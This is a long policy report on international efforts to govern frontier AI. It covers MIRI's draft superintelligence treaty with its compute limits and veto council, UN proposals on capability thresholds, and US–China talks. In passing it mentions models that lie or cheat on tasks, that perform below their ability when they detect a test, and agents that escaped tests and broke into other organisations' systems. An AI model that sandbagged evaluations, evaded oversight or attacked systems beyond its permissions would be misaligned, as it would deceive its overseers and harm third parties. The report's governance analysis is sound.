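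Fixed tests can't be adjusted to follow up on an unexpected result. A human auditor could follow up, but would learn secrets in the process. The strictest remedy is to use auditors who volunteer to work in physical isolation, and Baker and colleagues cite a 2025 Oxford study by Harack and colleagues for this option. An AI auditor might eventually do the job and have its memory erased afterwards, though both sides would first have to trust it.

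A security feature called Confidential Computing could do the same job inside ordinary AI chips. It lets several parties submit encrypted data to a program they have all approved, and releases only the agreed result. The UK's AI Security Institute has piloted this with Anthropic and OpenMined, a nonprofit that develops privacy software. Current versions do not cover the large groups of chips that train frontier models, according to Ansari, and they depend on the same imperfect chip security.

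Physical inspections raise fewer problems of this kind. Owners can remove data storage and send selected chips to a neutral site, so that no foreign inspector enters the data centre. However, declaring the locations of data centres gives a military rival a list of targets. Baker and colleagues point out that the United States and the Soviet Union accepted that risk when they told each other where their nuclear weapons were based.

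Governments may object more strongly to devices that can also switch chips off. A chip that stops working without a renewed licence would enforce an agreement as well as check it, but whoever issued the licences could shut down another country's AI industry. Requiring several governments to approve a shutdown would reduce that danger. Using devices that only record would be simpler for a first agreement.

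The parties must also decide who employs the inspectors. Countries may trust a neutral agency more than a rival's officials, but an agency takes longer to set up and has no spies or satellites of its own. Baker and colleagues suggest a compromise in which a national verification office hires citizens of third countries to conduct the interviews.

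## A drafted treaty with a veto-holding council

Researchers at MIRI, the nonprofit that turned from alignment research to policy in 2024, have drafted an agreement to stop anyone from building superintelligence. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) has fifteen articles, each with a commentary and historical precedents. The United States and China would lead the agreement, and each could veto its institutions' decisions. No state has adopted the text. Scher and colleagues offer it as an example for governments to rework, and call its numbers their best guesses.

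### What the parties would give up

Each party would promise not to develop superintelligence and to prevent anyone within its borders from doing so. The draft defines superintelligence as an AI that could plan and carry out the destruction of humanity. Nobody could safely test for that ability, so the draft limits the compute used in training. The parties would presume that anyone who exceeds the limits without permission is trying to build superintelligence, so inspectors would not have to prove intent.

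| Training | Compute (FLOP) | Rule |
|---|---|---|
| New model | Up to 10²² | No approval needed |
| New model | 10²² to 10²⁴ | Approval and monitoring |
| New model | Above 10²⁴ | Prohibited |
| Further training of an existing model | Above 10²³ | Prohibited |

A developer in the monitored band would have to give inspectors its code and supervised access to its data, and could use only techniques on an approved list. An American and a Chinese inspector, both on site, would each have to approve the run in writing. The agreement's technical body could exempt safe uses such as medical software or self-driving cars, even above 10²⁴ FLOP.

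Companies could keep running their existing models, but only on chips that inspectors can monitor. Any cluster with more computing power than 16 Nvidia H100 chips, which cost about $500,000 in 2025, would have to be in a declared facility within 120 days. Owners would keep their chips but would need permission to move them. If inspectors could not confirm what a cluster was doing, its owner would have to switch it off. The parties would also track new chips from the factory and normally refuse to sell them to countries outside the agreement.

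The last major limit is on research. The parties would ban or monitor work on more efficient training of general-purpose models, on training spread across many sites, and on better AI chips. Nobody could publish, teach or fund the prohibited work. Each country would set up an agency to penalise violations, and American and Chinese officials could interview people who used to do such research.

### Sixteen chips and the prohibited limit

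The limits on chips and on training fit together. Scher and colleagues assume that each H100 performs about 1.98 × 10¹⁵ operations a second, using numbers stored in eight bits, and that training uses half of that speed. The largest unregistered cluster would then need

10²⁴ / (16 × 1.98 × 10¹⁵ × 0.5) ≈ 6.3 × 10⁷ seconds

or two years, to reach the prohibited limit for a new model. The same cluster would reach the other levels as follows:

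| Compute (FLOP) | What it represents | Time on 16 H100s |
|---|---|---|
| 10²² | Monitoring begins | 7.3 days |
| 10²³ | Limit on further training of an existing model | 73 days |
| 10²⁴ | Limit for a new model | 2 years |
| 2 × 10²⁵ | Estimated compute for GPT-4 | 40 years |

A company could not secretly train a new GPT-4 this way. But a group with a downloaded model and a cluster too small to require registration could exceed the limit on further training in less than three months. Ten such clusters working together could reach 10²⁴ FLOP in 73 days. Linking them would break the rules, but inspectors would have more trouble finding ten small sites than one large one. MIRI's governance team wrote again about covert distributed training in an April 2026 post.

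Training GPT-4 took about 20 times as much compute as the limit allows, and Scher and colleagues count between 50 and 100 models above the limit by mid-2025. However, the ban would not push new models all the way back to 2022 abilities. If the compute needed for a given ability falls by two-thirds each year, developers can match GPT-4 within the limit less than three years after it was trained. Scher and colleagues set the limit below current practice to leave room for such gains. They cite the Washington Naval Treaty of 1922, which made naval powers scrap dozens of large warships, as a precedent for a limit below what countries already had.

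### Two members and two vetoes

An Executive Council would govern the agreement, with the United States and China as its first members. It would set policy, adopt the budget, approve special inspections and appoint a Director-General for a four-year term, renewable once. Every decision it initiates would need consensus. The Director-General would run the Coalition Technical Body, which would track chips, monitor training and propose new limits. Either Council member could veto the technical body's decisions.

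An earlier MIRI text, *A Draft of a Treaty, with Annotations*, accompanies the 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* by Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares. Its council distributes seats as the Security Council does and decides by majority vote, as the IAEA's Board does. The November version drops both features and gives every council member a veto, which no member had in the earlier draft.

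| | November 2025 agreement | Earlier MIRI draft | Security Council | IAEA Board |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Members | United States and China at first | 5 permanent members and 10 elected | 5 permanent members and 10 elected | 35 |
| Most decisions | Consensus | Majority | 9 of 15 votes | Majority |
| Who has a veto | Every member | Nobody | Permanent members | Nobody |
| Who pays | Executive Council members | All parties | All UN members | All IAEA members |

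Scher and colleagues explain that any workable agreement would have to include the two leading AI powers, and that a small council can change the rules quickly. They leave adding other members to negotiation, so Britain, France and Russia would lose the seats the earlier draft gave them. The commentary still compares the Executive Council to the IAEA's Board, but the IAEA's Board can outvote any of its members, so the comparison fits the earlier draft much better.

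The veto's effect depends on what happens when the two members disagree. A medium-sized training run needs approval from both countries' inspectors, so disagreement stops the run. At the Security Council, by contrast, disagreement usually leaves the accused state free to continue. But lowering a compute limit also needs both members' support. The Director-General could lower one immediately in an emergency, but the old limit would return after 30 days unless both members agreed to the change. As training becomes more efficient, either country could weaken the agreement by refusing to lower the limits.

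### How a dispute would run

Suppose American intelligence finds signs of an undeclared data centre in China. China would have to acknowledge a complaint within 36 hours and give an explanation within five days. The United States could then request a challenge inspection, a short-notice visit to a suspected site. But the Executive Council must approve the inspection by consensus, so China could veto it. If the site were in Brazil, the United States and China could order Brazil to open it within 24 hours, and Brazil would have no vote.

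Scher and colleagues modelled these inspections on the Chemical Weapons Convention. Under that convention, an inspection goes ahead unless three quarters of the council votes to stop it, and the accused state can't vote. With that rule, each of the two powers could inspect the other on request, up to the draft's limit of 20 inspections a year in any country. That rule would be better than the draft's, though both governments might find it hard to accept.

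The draft partly makes up for this weakness. Inspectors would already be working at every declared cluster, and the technical body would have to give both powers all the information it receives. Each power would also gather its own intelligence. Whistleblowers could report to the technical body in secret, and the parties would offer them and their families asylum.

If the evidence is credible, a party may respond without waiting for a vote. Article XII lists sanctions, visa bans and an appeal to the Security Council as the normal first steps. After that, or immediately in an emergency, a party could sabotage computers, seize chips or bomb a data centre. It would have to explain its purpose publicly, limit harm to civilians and stop once the threat ended. The Executive Council would review the attack afterwards, but the United States or China could block a finding against itself.

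Withdrawal would be harder than leaving the Non-Proliferation Treaty. A country would have to give 12 months' notice and, during that time, surrender or disable its large clusters and its equipment for making advanced chips. The other parties could still use force if it later tried to build superintelligence. These terms would prevent a small state from leaving as North Korea did, but would be much harder to impose on a nuclear power. Scher and colleagues suggest that the United States and China could install switches that let each disable the other's clusters, but they left that option out of the draft.

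### Why MIRI expects alignment to come too late

The argument for such severe limits starts with how developers make models. Training adjusts hundreds of billions or trillions of numbers inside a model, and nobody can read the model's goals from those numbers or edit them to set a chosen goal. Developers therefore have to judge a model largely by its behaviour, which may change in situations that training did not cover. Scher and colleagues also point to easier problems that companies have not solved. Users can still talk models into giving forbidden answers, and some models lie or cheat on tasks despite their developers' efforts to prevent it.

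They expect the hardest problems to appear only in systems so capable that people could not recover from a failure. They also think progress could accelerate if AI takes over AI research, which forecasters they cite expect to happen between 2028 and 2033. Since nobody can predict which training run will produce a dangerous ability, they would stop well before danger becomes likely.

They argue that a 10 per cent chance of extinction would be reason enough to stop, and don't claim to prove that alignment will fail. In a 2023 survey of researchers who publish at leading AI conferences, 38 per cent gave at least a 10 per cent chance to an extremely bad outcome, such as extinction, if AI comes to outperform people at every task. These probabilities are opinions about something that has never happened, so they can't be as precise as a nuclear plant's accident rate. But some of the people building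 the systems share the worry. Evan Hubinger, a researcher at Anthropic, wrote in September 2026 that "we do not yet have a plan to solve alignment for superintelligence", in a post quoted in Common Dreams' *Facing Up to the Existential Risk of Unaligned AI*.

One reply is that AI systems could do the alignment research. Scher and colleagues answer that early systems might be too weak to solve the problem, while stronger ones might not be safe enough to trust with it. Anthropic's August 2026 experiment makes this plan more plausible than when they wrote, but only for failures that researchers already understand well.

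The evidence supports a pause more strongly than it supports a very long one. MIRI's announcement of the agreement says a halt "could mean decades", but Scher and colleagues accept that five years might reduce the risk substantially. They would end the halt once alignment researchers had several years of success and broadly agreed that their methods work, and once strong controls on misuse were in place. The Executive Council would have to agree that these conditions had been met, so either member could prolong the halt for reasons unrelated to safety.

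### Lost benefits and forbidden research

Scher and colleagues acknowledge that the agreement would deprive the world of useful AI, hurt companies and financial markets, and end the American lead in AI. A hospital could still commission a model to read scans, but it would not get the next generation of general models, which might help with many problems that nobody has thought to build a specialized tool for. They reply that present models would remain available and that extinction would be much worse. How convincing this is depends on how likely extinction is. Someone who puts the danger at one in a thousand may reasonably reject losses that would seem small at one in ten.

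Scher and colleagues describe restrictions on research as "normally a bad idea" but see no alternative. If training becomes three times as efficient each year, then after three years the two-year run on 16 chips would be equivalent to about 2.7 × 10²⁵ FLOP today, more than GPT-4 used. Eventually inspectors would have to monitor home computers. A single discovery can also save years of work. They cite an estimate that the transformer, the design behind current language models, reduced the compute needed by a factor of 7.2. In December 2025 MIRI's team suggested that efficiency might be improving 60-fold a year for developers catching up with the frontier. At that rate, the limits would be out of date within months unless the research ban worked.

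The treaty's restrictions on research may not be enforceable. About 5,000 technical staff work at the leading AI companies, so intelligence agencies could probably notice a large secret project. Scher and colleagues admit that a few people exploring a different approach on ordinary computers would be much harder to find. In the United States, a ban on publication could also conflict with the First Amendment. The government tried in 1979 to stop *The Progressive* from printing an article on the hydrogen bomb, but dropped the case before the Supreme Court could rule.

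The ban could slow alignment work too. Researchers may need to experiment on models more capable than today's, and a method that makes a model easier to control can also make it more useful. The technical body could allow exceptions for safety research, but either power could veto them. People who favour a slower, supervised build-up would instead let developers continue if they can show they control each new system. That would produce better evidence about alignment, but inspectors would have to recognise a dangerous system before it was too late, which MIRI thinks nobody can do reliably.

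### Power in two capitals

Unlike the Security Council, the Executive Council could amend its founding agreement by a consensus of its members, and the changes would take effect for every other party. Countries outside the council, such as India or Nigeria, could recommend amendments and attend a review conference every three years, but could not vote on their own obligations. The earlier draft gave each party a vote at an annual conference. A country that did not join the agreement could not buy advanced chips from those that did, and might face an attack on its data centres.

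Governments could also misuse the domestic controls. A register of AI researchers and their jobs would help an authoritarian state watch people who could expose its surveillance programmes. Scher and colleagues propose narrow legal powers, transparency and multilateral control as safeguards. They also argue that the present course is worse, because a private company could end up with an aligned superintelligence, leaving one to ten people in control of the most powerful technology ever built.

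That is a good reason to prevent a company from controlling superintelligence, but a weaker reason to let two governments write the rules for everyone else. Restoring the conference from the earlier draft, at least for permanent changes, would give other countries some protection without slowing emergency decisions.

### Force against violators

The provisions on force are the draft's most dangerous part. Scher and colleagues justify them with the right of self-defence in Article 51 of the UN Charter. That article refers to an armed attack, and governments have long disputed whether it permits force before one occurs. Training a model is not an armed attack in any ordinary sense. The parties could promise not to retaliate against one another for a justified strike, but they could not give up the rights of a country that had not signed the treaty.

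Mistakes are likely because inspectors and spies rarely have complete evidence. A government could mistake a climate simulation for forbidden training, or pretend to. Scher and colleagues reply that states already attack programmes they fear, as Israel and the United States did in Iran in 2025, and that clear rules would make such attacks rarer and more limited. Abecassis compares the agreement to a defensive military coalition of former rivals facing a common threat. The comparison works best when the violator is a weak state and both leading powers agree about the danger. If one of those powers is the violator, the other would have to threaten a nuclear-armed country, and the agreement would add little to the options it already has.

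The draft assumes that existing models are not dangerous enough to need close supervision while they run. Scher and colleagues made that judgement about the models of August 2025, and warned that later ones might need much more intrusive monitoring. By the summer of 2026, OpenAI's agents were breaking into other organisations' systems, including Hugging Face's. An agreement signed now would need rules for using models as well as training them.

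### Whether Washington and Beijing would sign

Scher and colleagues acknowledge that neither the US nor the Chinese government was worried enough in mid-2025 to halt AI development. They estimate that if the United States paused alone, a Chinese company would catch up in about six months. If both countries paused without stopping others, the next developer might take a couple of years to catch up.

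MIRI's *Summary* (2026), published in May, keeps the same compute limits and answers doubts about political will by arguing that it often seems absent until a crisis or public pressure changes that. It describes a gradual route in which the two governments would first start tracking their chips and promise not to use AI to attack critical infrastructure. They would then open secure lines of communication and notify each other of major training runs, and only later negotiate limits that each could check. This is more realistic than asking for the whole agreement at once, but the early steps would not slow AI development, so they would take time that MIRI believes the world may not have.

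On 8 September 2026, Alex Sobel, a British MP, introduced a bill that would ban superintelligence in Britain and require the government to champion an international ban, according to Miotti's *Superintelligent AI is an extinction risk. We must ban it*. More than 70 MPs and peers asked Andy Burnham, the prime minister, to support it, but the government said it was not the right approach, as Stan reported in *70 UK lawmakers want a superintelligence ban, No 10 says no* (2026).

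Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar proposed a bill in the US Congress to ban superintelligence on 23 September, the day of the Security Council meeting. The bill's definition of superintelligence is close to MIRI's and includes any system capable of planning humanity's destruction. Scripps News' *Sanders unveils bill to ban AI 'superintelligence'* reports that the bill would also pause work on the most powerful systems until a new federal department had written safety rules, and that offenders could face 20 years in prison. The bill has little chance in the Republican-controlled Congress. It also calls for international cooperation, but the day before it was proposed, Trump told the General Assembly that the United States "rejects any attempt to construct a globalist scheme to ...", as quoted in Global News' *AI ‘superintelligence’ ban proposed in U.S. as rogue agent concerns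 ramp up*.

Andrea Miotti, who runs the campaign group ControlAI, argued in Persuasion in June that people had once thought nuclear non-proliferation was impossible too. But the United States and the Soviet Union kept their own weapons under the Non-Proliferation Treaty, whereas MIRI wants both leading AI powers to stop. MIRI has also collected Chinese statements since 2017 to show that Beijing is willing to discuss global AI governance, but a willingness to talk is weak evidence that China would accept a halt. An offer to let American inspectors into a Chinese data centre would be much stronger evidence, because the draft requires their approval for every training run above 10²² FLOP.

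## The 2026 proposals for a UN institution on frontier AI

On 21 September 2026, two days before the Security Council met to discuss loss of control over AI, the leaders of Finland and Norway asked UN members to consider a new institution for frontier AI. It would set standards, make them verifiable, and bring governments together when models crossed capability thresholds. Two more appeals followed in November, from Paris and Bridgetown, the capital of Barbados. None of the three creates legal duties, and by late November neither the United States nor China had publicly backed any of them.

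### Three demands from Finland and Norway

Jonas Gahr Støre, the Norwegian prime minister, gave his reasons a few days before the launch. If three heads of arms companies had said they were losing control of their products, governments would have stepped in, he told the news agency NTB, in remarks carried by Digi.no's *KI-advarsler har fått Støre til å ringe utlandet* (2026). He and Alexander Stubb, the Finnish president, then gathered signatures for a short statement, which appears in full in the President of the Republic of Finland's *A Call for Control of Frontier AI Models* (2026). It makes three demands:

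1. Companies should develop transparent safety protocols. These would include mandatory testing before deployment and independent evaluation, with enough access for evaluators to assess the risks.
2. Governments and regional organisations should coordinate common standards and share reports of serious incidents. They should also ensure that every region has access to scientific expertise and trusted evaluation.
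3. UN members should build on existing international mechanisms and "explore creating an international institution" with the three functions described above.

The signatories promised very little. Testing becomes mandatory only when a government passes a law, and a country can explore an institution for years without founding one. *World leaders call for global oversight of frontier AI models* (Hindustan Times, 2026) notes that the signatories created no agency, set no thresholds and established no worldwide testing regime. They also did not call outright for slower development, although Amodei had done so nine days earlier.

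Twenty-two people signed at the launch. Two were Finnish and one was the president of the European Commission, so the list covered 20 countries, including Australia, Canada, Germany, Kenya, Singapore and South Africa. Britain, China, France and the United States were not on it. By late November, 32 states and the Commission had signed, according to figures from Amandeep Singh Gill, the UN envoy for digital technologies, in HeadTopics' *UN Secretary-General to Host AI Safety Summit in Barbados*. He didn't name the new signatories, so his count doesn't show whether France had joined.

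Støre compared the proposed institution to the IAEA (News, *Norway, Finland propose international body to oversee AI development*, 2026). The comparison fits the institution's role in verification better than its role in convening governments. The IAEA's Board refers a country to the Security Council for breaking a rule, whereas the new institution would convene governments when a model reached a certain capability, even if its developer had done nothing wrong.

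### One crossing, step by step

Governments can agree to meet more easily than they can agree to stop, because they only have to decide in advance which test result would trigger a meeting, not what they would do about a model that nobody has built. They would still have to settle who does the testing, who declares that a model has crossed the threshold, who must attend, and what the meeting may decide.

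Suppose the institution exists and its members have set a threshold for hacking. A model crosses it if it takes over a simulated electricity network in at least 30 of 100 attempts, with its safeguards off and no human help. A Canadian company tests a nearly finished model, which succeeds 34 times. Canada's government testers repeat the test, and the model succeeds 27 times.

Both teams may have run the test correctly, because 100 attempts give only a rough estimate and both results are consistent with a true success rate of 30 per cent. A model with a true rate of 25 per cent would still reach the threshold about 15 per cent of the time, and one with a true rate of 35 per cent would miss it about 12 per cent of the time. With 1,000 attempts and a threshold of 300, each error would happen less than once in a thousand tests, but long hacking tasks are expensive to run. More attempts also do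 not help if the model detects the test and performs below its ability, the problem Rost raised about inspection.

Someone then has to declare that the model has crossed the threshold. If the rule pools the two teams' results, the model has crossed it, with 61 successes in 200 attempts (30.5 per cent), but if both teams must reach 30 per cent, it has not. An automatic rule is fast and hard to influence, but the people who write it have to foresee such cases. The alternative is to let an official decide, as the director-general of the World Health Organization does when declaring international health emergencies after hearing a committee of experts. That committee was divided over the new coronavirus on 22 and 23 January 2020, and the director-general did not declare an emergency until 30 January. A vote by member states could take even longer, and the developer's home government would lobby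 against a declaration.

Canada would have to attend the meeting, and the company would have to explain its results. The most useful other participants would be the United States and China, because their developers are likely to cross next. If those two governments stayed away, the others could warn electricity companies but couldn't learn how close the next model is to crossing. If the company were in California instead, the institution might never receive the test results, since no American law would require anyone to send them.

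The mildest option would be for the meeting to share the findings in confidence so that network operators can fix the weaknesses. It could go further and ask every government to run the same test on its own developers. A stronger step would be to recommend that the Canadian company, and others with similar models, delay release for 60 days. This would be a version of Alaga and Schuett's coordinated pause with governments in charge. A binding order would need a treaty or a Security Council decision.

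| Step | In the example | What the signatories asked for | What they left open |
|---|---|---|---|
| Measuring | The company finds 34 successes and the government finds 27 | Testing before deployment, by qualified evaluators with enough access | Who appoints the evaluators, whose result counts, and what happens if a model crosses during training |
| Declaring | Pooled results give 30.5 per cent | Capability thresholds | The thresholds themselves and who applies them |
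| Attending | Canada comes, and the United States and China may not | That the institution be able to convene states | Whether anyone must come, and whether companies may |
| Deciding | A recommended delay of 60 days | Nothing specific | Everything from sharing information to ordering a pause |

The gap in timing matters most for safety. OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face during an internal test, so a threshold that applies only before deployment could bring governments together too late. Testing at fixed points during training would give them more warning but cost the developer more.

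A declaration could also do harm, because thieves would learn which company to steal from and rivals would learn that the ability is within reach. In the race models, competitors cut safety when they learn they are nearly level. A developer might also avoid the meeting by testing less thoroughly or by tuning its model to score 29. Notifying governments confidentially would reduce the danger from disclosure. The danger that developers will avoid the meeting is a reason to have outsiders run the tests.

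### What the Paris signatories promised

On 9 November Emmanuel Macron, the French president, held a meeting with about 50 participants, some of them by video. The leaders of eight other countries took part, including Britain and Japan, as did the US Treasury secretary. It ended with the Paris Call for AI Safety and Security. Haber's *Yapay zeka güvenliği için ülkeler ve teknoloji devleri güçlerini birleştirdi* (2026) gives the first signatories, as listed by the Canadian prime minister's office:

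- **Countries:** Bahrain, Canada, Finland, France, the Netherlands and Norway.
- **Companies:** Anthropic, Black Forest Labs, Cohere, Domyn, Hugging Face, Microsoft, Mistral AI, OpenAI, Sakana AI and Synthesia.
- **Civil society organisations:** AI Safety Connect, Ifri, LawZero and SaferAI.

All of the six countries except France had also signed the Finnish-Norwegian call at its launch. The companies were the main addition. The US government did not sign, but OpenAI, Anthropic and Microsoft did, so the Paris Call covers more of the world's frontier development than the 20 governments did in September. BetaKit's *Government of Canada signs international declaration on AI safety and security* noted that Google and Meta did not sign.

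The signatories agreed to build a common framework for evaluating and managing the risks of advanced models. According to the French presidency's account, which ABC Color's *Macron reúne a gobiernos y empresas tecnológicas para impulsar la seguridad* (2026) summarises, evaluators would look especially at cyberattacks, at nuclear, radiological, biological and chemical risks, and at loss of control. They would draw on an existing international network for measuring advanced AI, and non-sensitive results would go into a public repository in a standard format. Developers promised to disclose known risks, to let qualified outsiders evaluate their models and to have a means of shutting them down. Governments promised to clarify who is liable for large-scale harm, including cross-border harm, and planned confidential channels for whistleblowers.

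A standard format would help, because each company now reports its tests in its own way. But the results that matter most for a hacking threshold may be too sensitive to publish. The repository would then hold mainly reassuring results, and governments would need a second, confidential set.

The agreement signed in Paris was weaker than the original idea of a threshold meeting. The signatories agreed to strengthen early warnings and to study a "specific mechanism" for international cooperation, which might one day convene governments but doesn't have to. The French communiqué contains no timetable and no sanctions, according to Libnanews' *International security of the AI* (2026). Florian Martin-Bariteau of the University of Ottawa approved of the content but told Global News that it would never work without regulators to follow it up (*Canada joins AI safety declaration but without ‘teeth,’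 what can it do?*). His concern is reasonable, since the companies made similar promises at Seoul in 2024 and judged for themselves whether they had kept them.

Macron suggested one possible penalty in a message to the Bridgetown summit, arguing that agreeing to the principles should be a condition of access to markets. France could not impose this condition alone, because the EU makes the rules for its single market. If the EU imposed it, Google and Meta would have a much stronger reason to sign.

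### A framework within a year

The UN and Barbados held the Bridgetown Special Summit on AI Safety on 23 November. Arab News' *UN chief calls for AI risk management framework within a year* reported that Secretary-General António Guterres asked member states to develop a multilateral framework for managing AI risks "within the next year", with independent and credible oversight. According to Noroeste's *Guterres advierte que la IA traerá un cambio histórico de poder*, he wanted the framework to include shared safety measures, common approaches to testing, clear standards, basic transparency, independent evaluation of advanced models, and help for countries to put these measures into practice.

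That list includes neither a capability threshold nor an emergency meeting, though Guterres had welcomed both in September when he endorsed the Finnish-Norwegian call. In Bridgetown he sought national approaches that work together, not a single model for every country. WAM's *UN chief urges global AI safety framework as risks outpace safeguards* (2026) mentions comparable assessments, common terms and shared lessons from serious incidents. These are modest aims, but a threshold would depend on them. In the Canadian example, governments could not have compared the two results if the testers had used different simulated networks.

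The hosts' closing declaration is a political appeal without firm funding, according to Berliner Zeitung's *Größter Machttransfer in der Geschichte der Menschheit*. Gill had said beforehand that the framework would be neither a treaty nor a regulation. The three initiatives compare as follows:

| | Finnish-Norwegian call | Paris Call | Bridgetown appeal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Date in 2026 | 21 September | 9 November | 23 November |
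| First supporters | Leaders of 20 countries and the European Commission | 6 countries, 10 companies and 4 civil society organisations | The UN Secretary-General and Barbados |
| Count in late November | 32 states and the Commission | 17 states and 10 developers (Gill), or 18 leaders and 11 AI leaders (Macron) | No published list |
| Main aim | Explore an institution | Common evaluation and early warning | A risk framework within a year |
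| Legal force | None | None | None |

Macron's figures for the Paris Call come from dpa-AFX's *UN Chief Urges Talks On Global AI Safety Framework* (2026). They may differ from Gill's because Macron counted people and Gill counted states and companies, or because others signed between the two counts.

### The panel and the dialogue that already exist

The UN already has two AI bodies, which the General Assembly created in August 2025. The Independent International Scientific Panel on AI has 40 experts who assess the evidence on non-military AI without telling governments what to do. The Global Dialogue on AI Governance is a forum where all member states can discuss policy with each other and with companies and researchers.

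The panel released its first thematic brief, on misaligned agents, on the day Stubb and Støre launched their call. The Straits Times' *Singapore joins EU and other nations in call for control* reported the panel's warning that current safeguards were "unravelling". Guterres encouraged frontier companies and safety institutes to engage with the panel, according to Asianet Newsable's *UN Chief Welcomes Call for Control of Frontier AI Models by Finland* (2026). The panel needs their help because it has no right to test unreleased models. It can explain to governments why agents escape from tests but can't warn them when a particular agent is about to escape.

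The Dialogue first met in July 2026. Guterres said that 111 of the participating countries had never taken part in a discussion on AI. It will hold a plenary on 15 December and a session in May 2027, about halfway through the year Guterres set for the framework. The May session would be a natural place to discuss a draft, but the Dialogue cannot adopt binding rules. Guterres leaves office at the end of December, so his successor will have to hold governments to the deadline.

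### A new agency or the old ones

The signatories to Stubb and Støre's proposal asked UN members to build on what exists and to explore something new. The right mix differs among the three functions they named. Setting standards does not require a new agency, since national safety institutes and international standards bodies already write tests and technical rules. Convening may not require one either, because Article 99 of the UN Charter lets the Secretary-General bring any matter that may threaten peace to the Security Council. He could do this on the same day as a serious test result, and a veto could not stop the Council from meeting.

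Verification requires an institution that can employ testers, protect the secrets they see and legally enter a company. The panel and the Dialogue were not designed for this, and other governments may not trust national institutes to do it. Verification is therefore the strongest argument for a new agency, and also the reason that creating one would take time. The IAEA came into being in July 1957, more than three years after Dwight Eisenhower proposed it in December 1953.

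Matthias Spielkamp, who heads the Berlin campaign group AlgorithmWatch, objects to that delay. In remarks reported in cash.ch's *Staatschefs fordern strenge Kontrolle hochentwickelter KI*, he argued that governments are losing control of companies, not of a technology. He said a worldwide agreement would take years, while the EU and the United States could already enforce their laws on AI and hacking. He expects that prison sentences for executives or fines in the billions would soon end the companies' recklessness.

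Governments can do much of what Spielkamp wants without waiting for the UN. The EU's AI Act already requires developers of the riskiest general-purpose models to assess dangers and report serious incidents. But some international agreements are quick. After the Chernobyl reactor exploded in April 1986, governments adopted a convention on early notification of nuclear accidents within five months, and it took effect in October. It requires states to warn others when radiation may cross a border, and places no limits on reactors. A convention on escaped AI agents could be equally narrow, requiring only warnings. It would still depend on national laws that require companies to tell their own governments, so enforcing those laws first would be useful.

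### Everyone or a small club

A UN body open to all 193 member states has an obvious claim to legitimacy, and it includes countries whose networks an AI agent may pass through on its way to a target. It is also slow, and if it works by consensus, one government can hold up the rest. The General Assembly avoided that problem in February 2026 by voting 117 to 2 to appoint the members of the Scientific Panel, which then began work. The two votes against came from Paraguay and the United States, which has the most frontier AI developers.

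Clubs move faster. Macron's came seven weeks after the Finnish-Norwegian call and already included companies. Karadeglija (2026) reported in *Canada joins calls for stronger oversight of AI* that Mark Carney, the Canadian prime minister, has discussed another club with fellow leaders, a "technology stability" board to regulate AI. The name recalls the Financial Stability Board, which the G20 countries founded in 2009 and Carney used to chair. That board brings together large economies, including the United States and China, and relies on national regulators to adopt its standards.

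A club can also influence outsiders. The Financial Action Task Force, which sets rules against money laundering, has about 40 members, but more than 200 countries and territories have committed to its standards. One reason is that banks become wary of countries on its lists. Macron's condition on market access would work similarly.

Which governments attend a threshold meeting matters more than how many. Five countries that host all the leading developers could compare results within days, while 100 others could only issue warnings. No such group exists yet. A universal body seems better suited to incident reports and common terms, which become more useful as more countries adopt them. Its members would still need a way to receive results from companies whose governments don't join. The Paris Call offers a partial one, since companies have signed it.

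### The American objection

Trump and Kratsios objected at the UN in September partly on grounds of sovereignty. American voters did not choose the officials who would run a UN agency, and most of its important decisions would concern American companies. Thresholds make this worse from Washington's point of view, because American models will usually cross them first as long as American developers lead. Most emergency meetings would therefore be about American models, and rivals could ask for delays that helped them catch up.

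One answer is that a meeting to exchange results does not control anyone. Guterres also said in Bridgetown that he did not want to stop innovation, and Gill described the framework as neither a treaty nor regulation, apparently to reassure sceptical governments. But an institution limited to such meetings would lack most of the power that made it attractive. A fairer design would apply any recommended delay to every developer with a comparable model, including those that have not yet announced one. That would protect the American lead, but only if inspectors could find the other models.

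The United States would gain too. A foreign company could be the first to release a downloadable model that can attack electricity networks, and early notice would help American operators as much as anyone. The US would gain less than most countries because its government has its own testers and intelligence agencies, but it has kept following the talks. Its Treasury secretary joined the Paris meeting, and the UN expected a senior American diplomat in Bridgetown.

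### Countries that only receive the models

Mia Mottley, the prime minister of Barbados, complained that small states often have no say in rules that affect them. These states also have fewer means of protecting themselves. Gill cited World Bank figures showing that high-income countries have 500 incident response teams and low-income countries have six. A government without such a team could learn at a threshold meeting that a model can attack electricity networks, and have nobody to send to its power company.

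Guterres has proposed a fund for building AI capacity, with a target of about $3 billion in initial pledges. The Bridgetown declaration names no donors. Split equally among 130 developing countries, the money would come to about $23 million each, which would pay for a team of testers and responders for some years but not for a large data centre. Sharing processors within a region, which participants also discussed, would make the money go further. Local testing is worth funding because models can behave differently across languages. Vukosi Marivate, a member of the Scientific Panel, said models performed much worse in African languages and Caribbean creoles. A safety test in English may therefore miss a failure in Haitian Creole.

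Mottley also thought that an AI company should pay if one of its agents hacked a bank in Barbados, and that her government should have a switch to cut off a model in an emergency. She would make the switch a condition of sale. It could stop a service that Barbados had bought, but not an agent attacking from a server abroad or a model already downloaded. Liability would cover more of these cases if a court in the company's country enforced the judgment. The Paris signatories promised to clarify liability across borders, which gives small states something specific to ask for.

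Barbados is a small market, so a large company could refuse its terms, but it would be harder to refuse many small states buying together. TechCentral.ie's *UN chief Guterres calls for global framework to manage risks* reported that Mottley also wanted countries to develop AI locally, which would reduce their dependence but take much longer. Until then, these countries will have to rely on the governments that host AI developers to warn them of a dangerous model. In September the two most important of those governments agreed to talk with each other about AI incidents.

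## The dialogue between the United States and China

In September 2026 the United States and China agreed to hold talks on AI and to set up a channel for warning each other about AI incidents. Such a channel is a standing line of communication between two governments, with staff at each end who can send and answer messages when something goes wrong. It does not limit what either side builds or give either side a right to inspect the other.

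### From Geneva to Washington

American and Chinese officials held their first formal talks on AI in Geneva on 14 May 2024. The Americans raised China's misuse of AI, the Chinese objected to American restrictions on technology, and the two sides issued no joint statement. In November 2024 Joe Biden and Xi Jinping met in Lima and affirmed that humans should keep control over the decision to use nuclear weapons. Both governments published this position, but neither offered the other a way to verify that it was being followed.

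The subject came up again when Donald Trump visited Beijing in May 2026. Lawder (2026) reported in *US, China Are Discussing AI Guardrails to Safeguard Most Powerful Models* that the two governments planned a protocol to keep criminals and other non-state groups from exploiting the strongest models. Scott Bessent, the US Treasury secretary, thought China wanted to discuss guardrails because the United States was ahead in AI.

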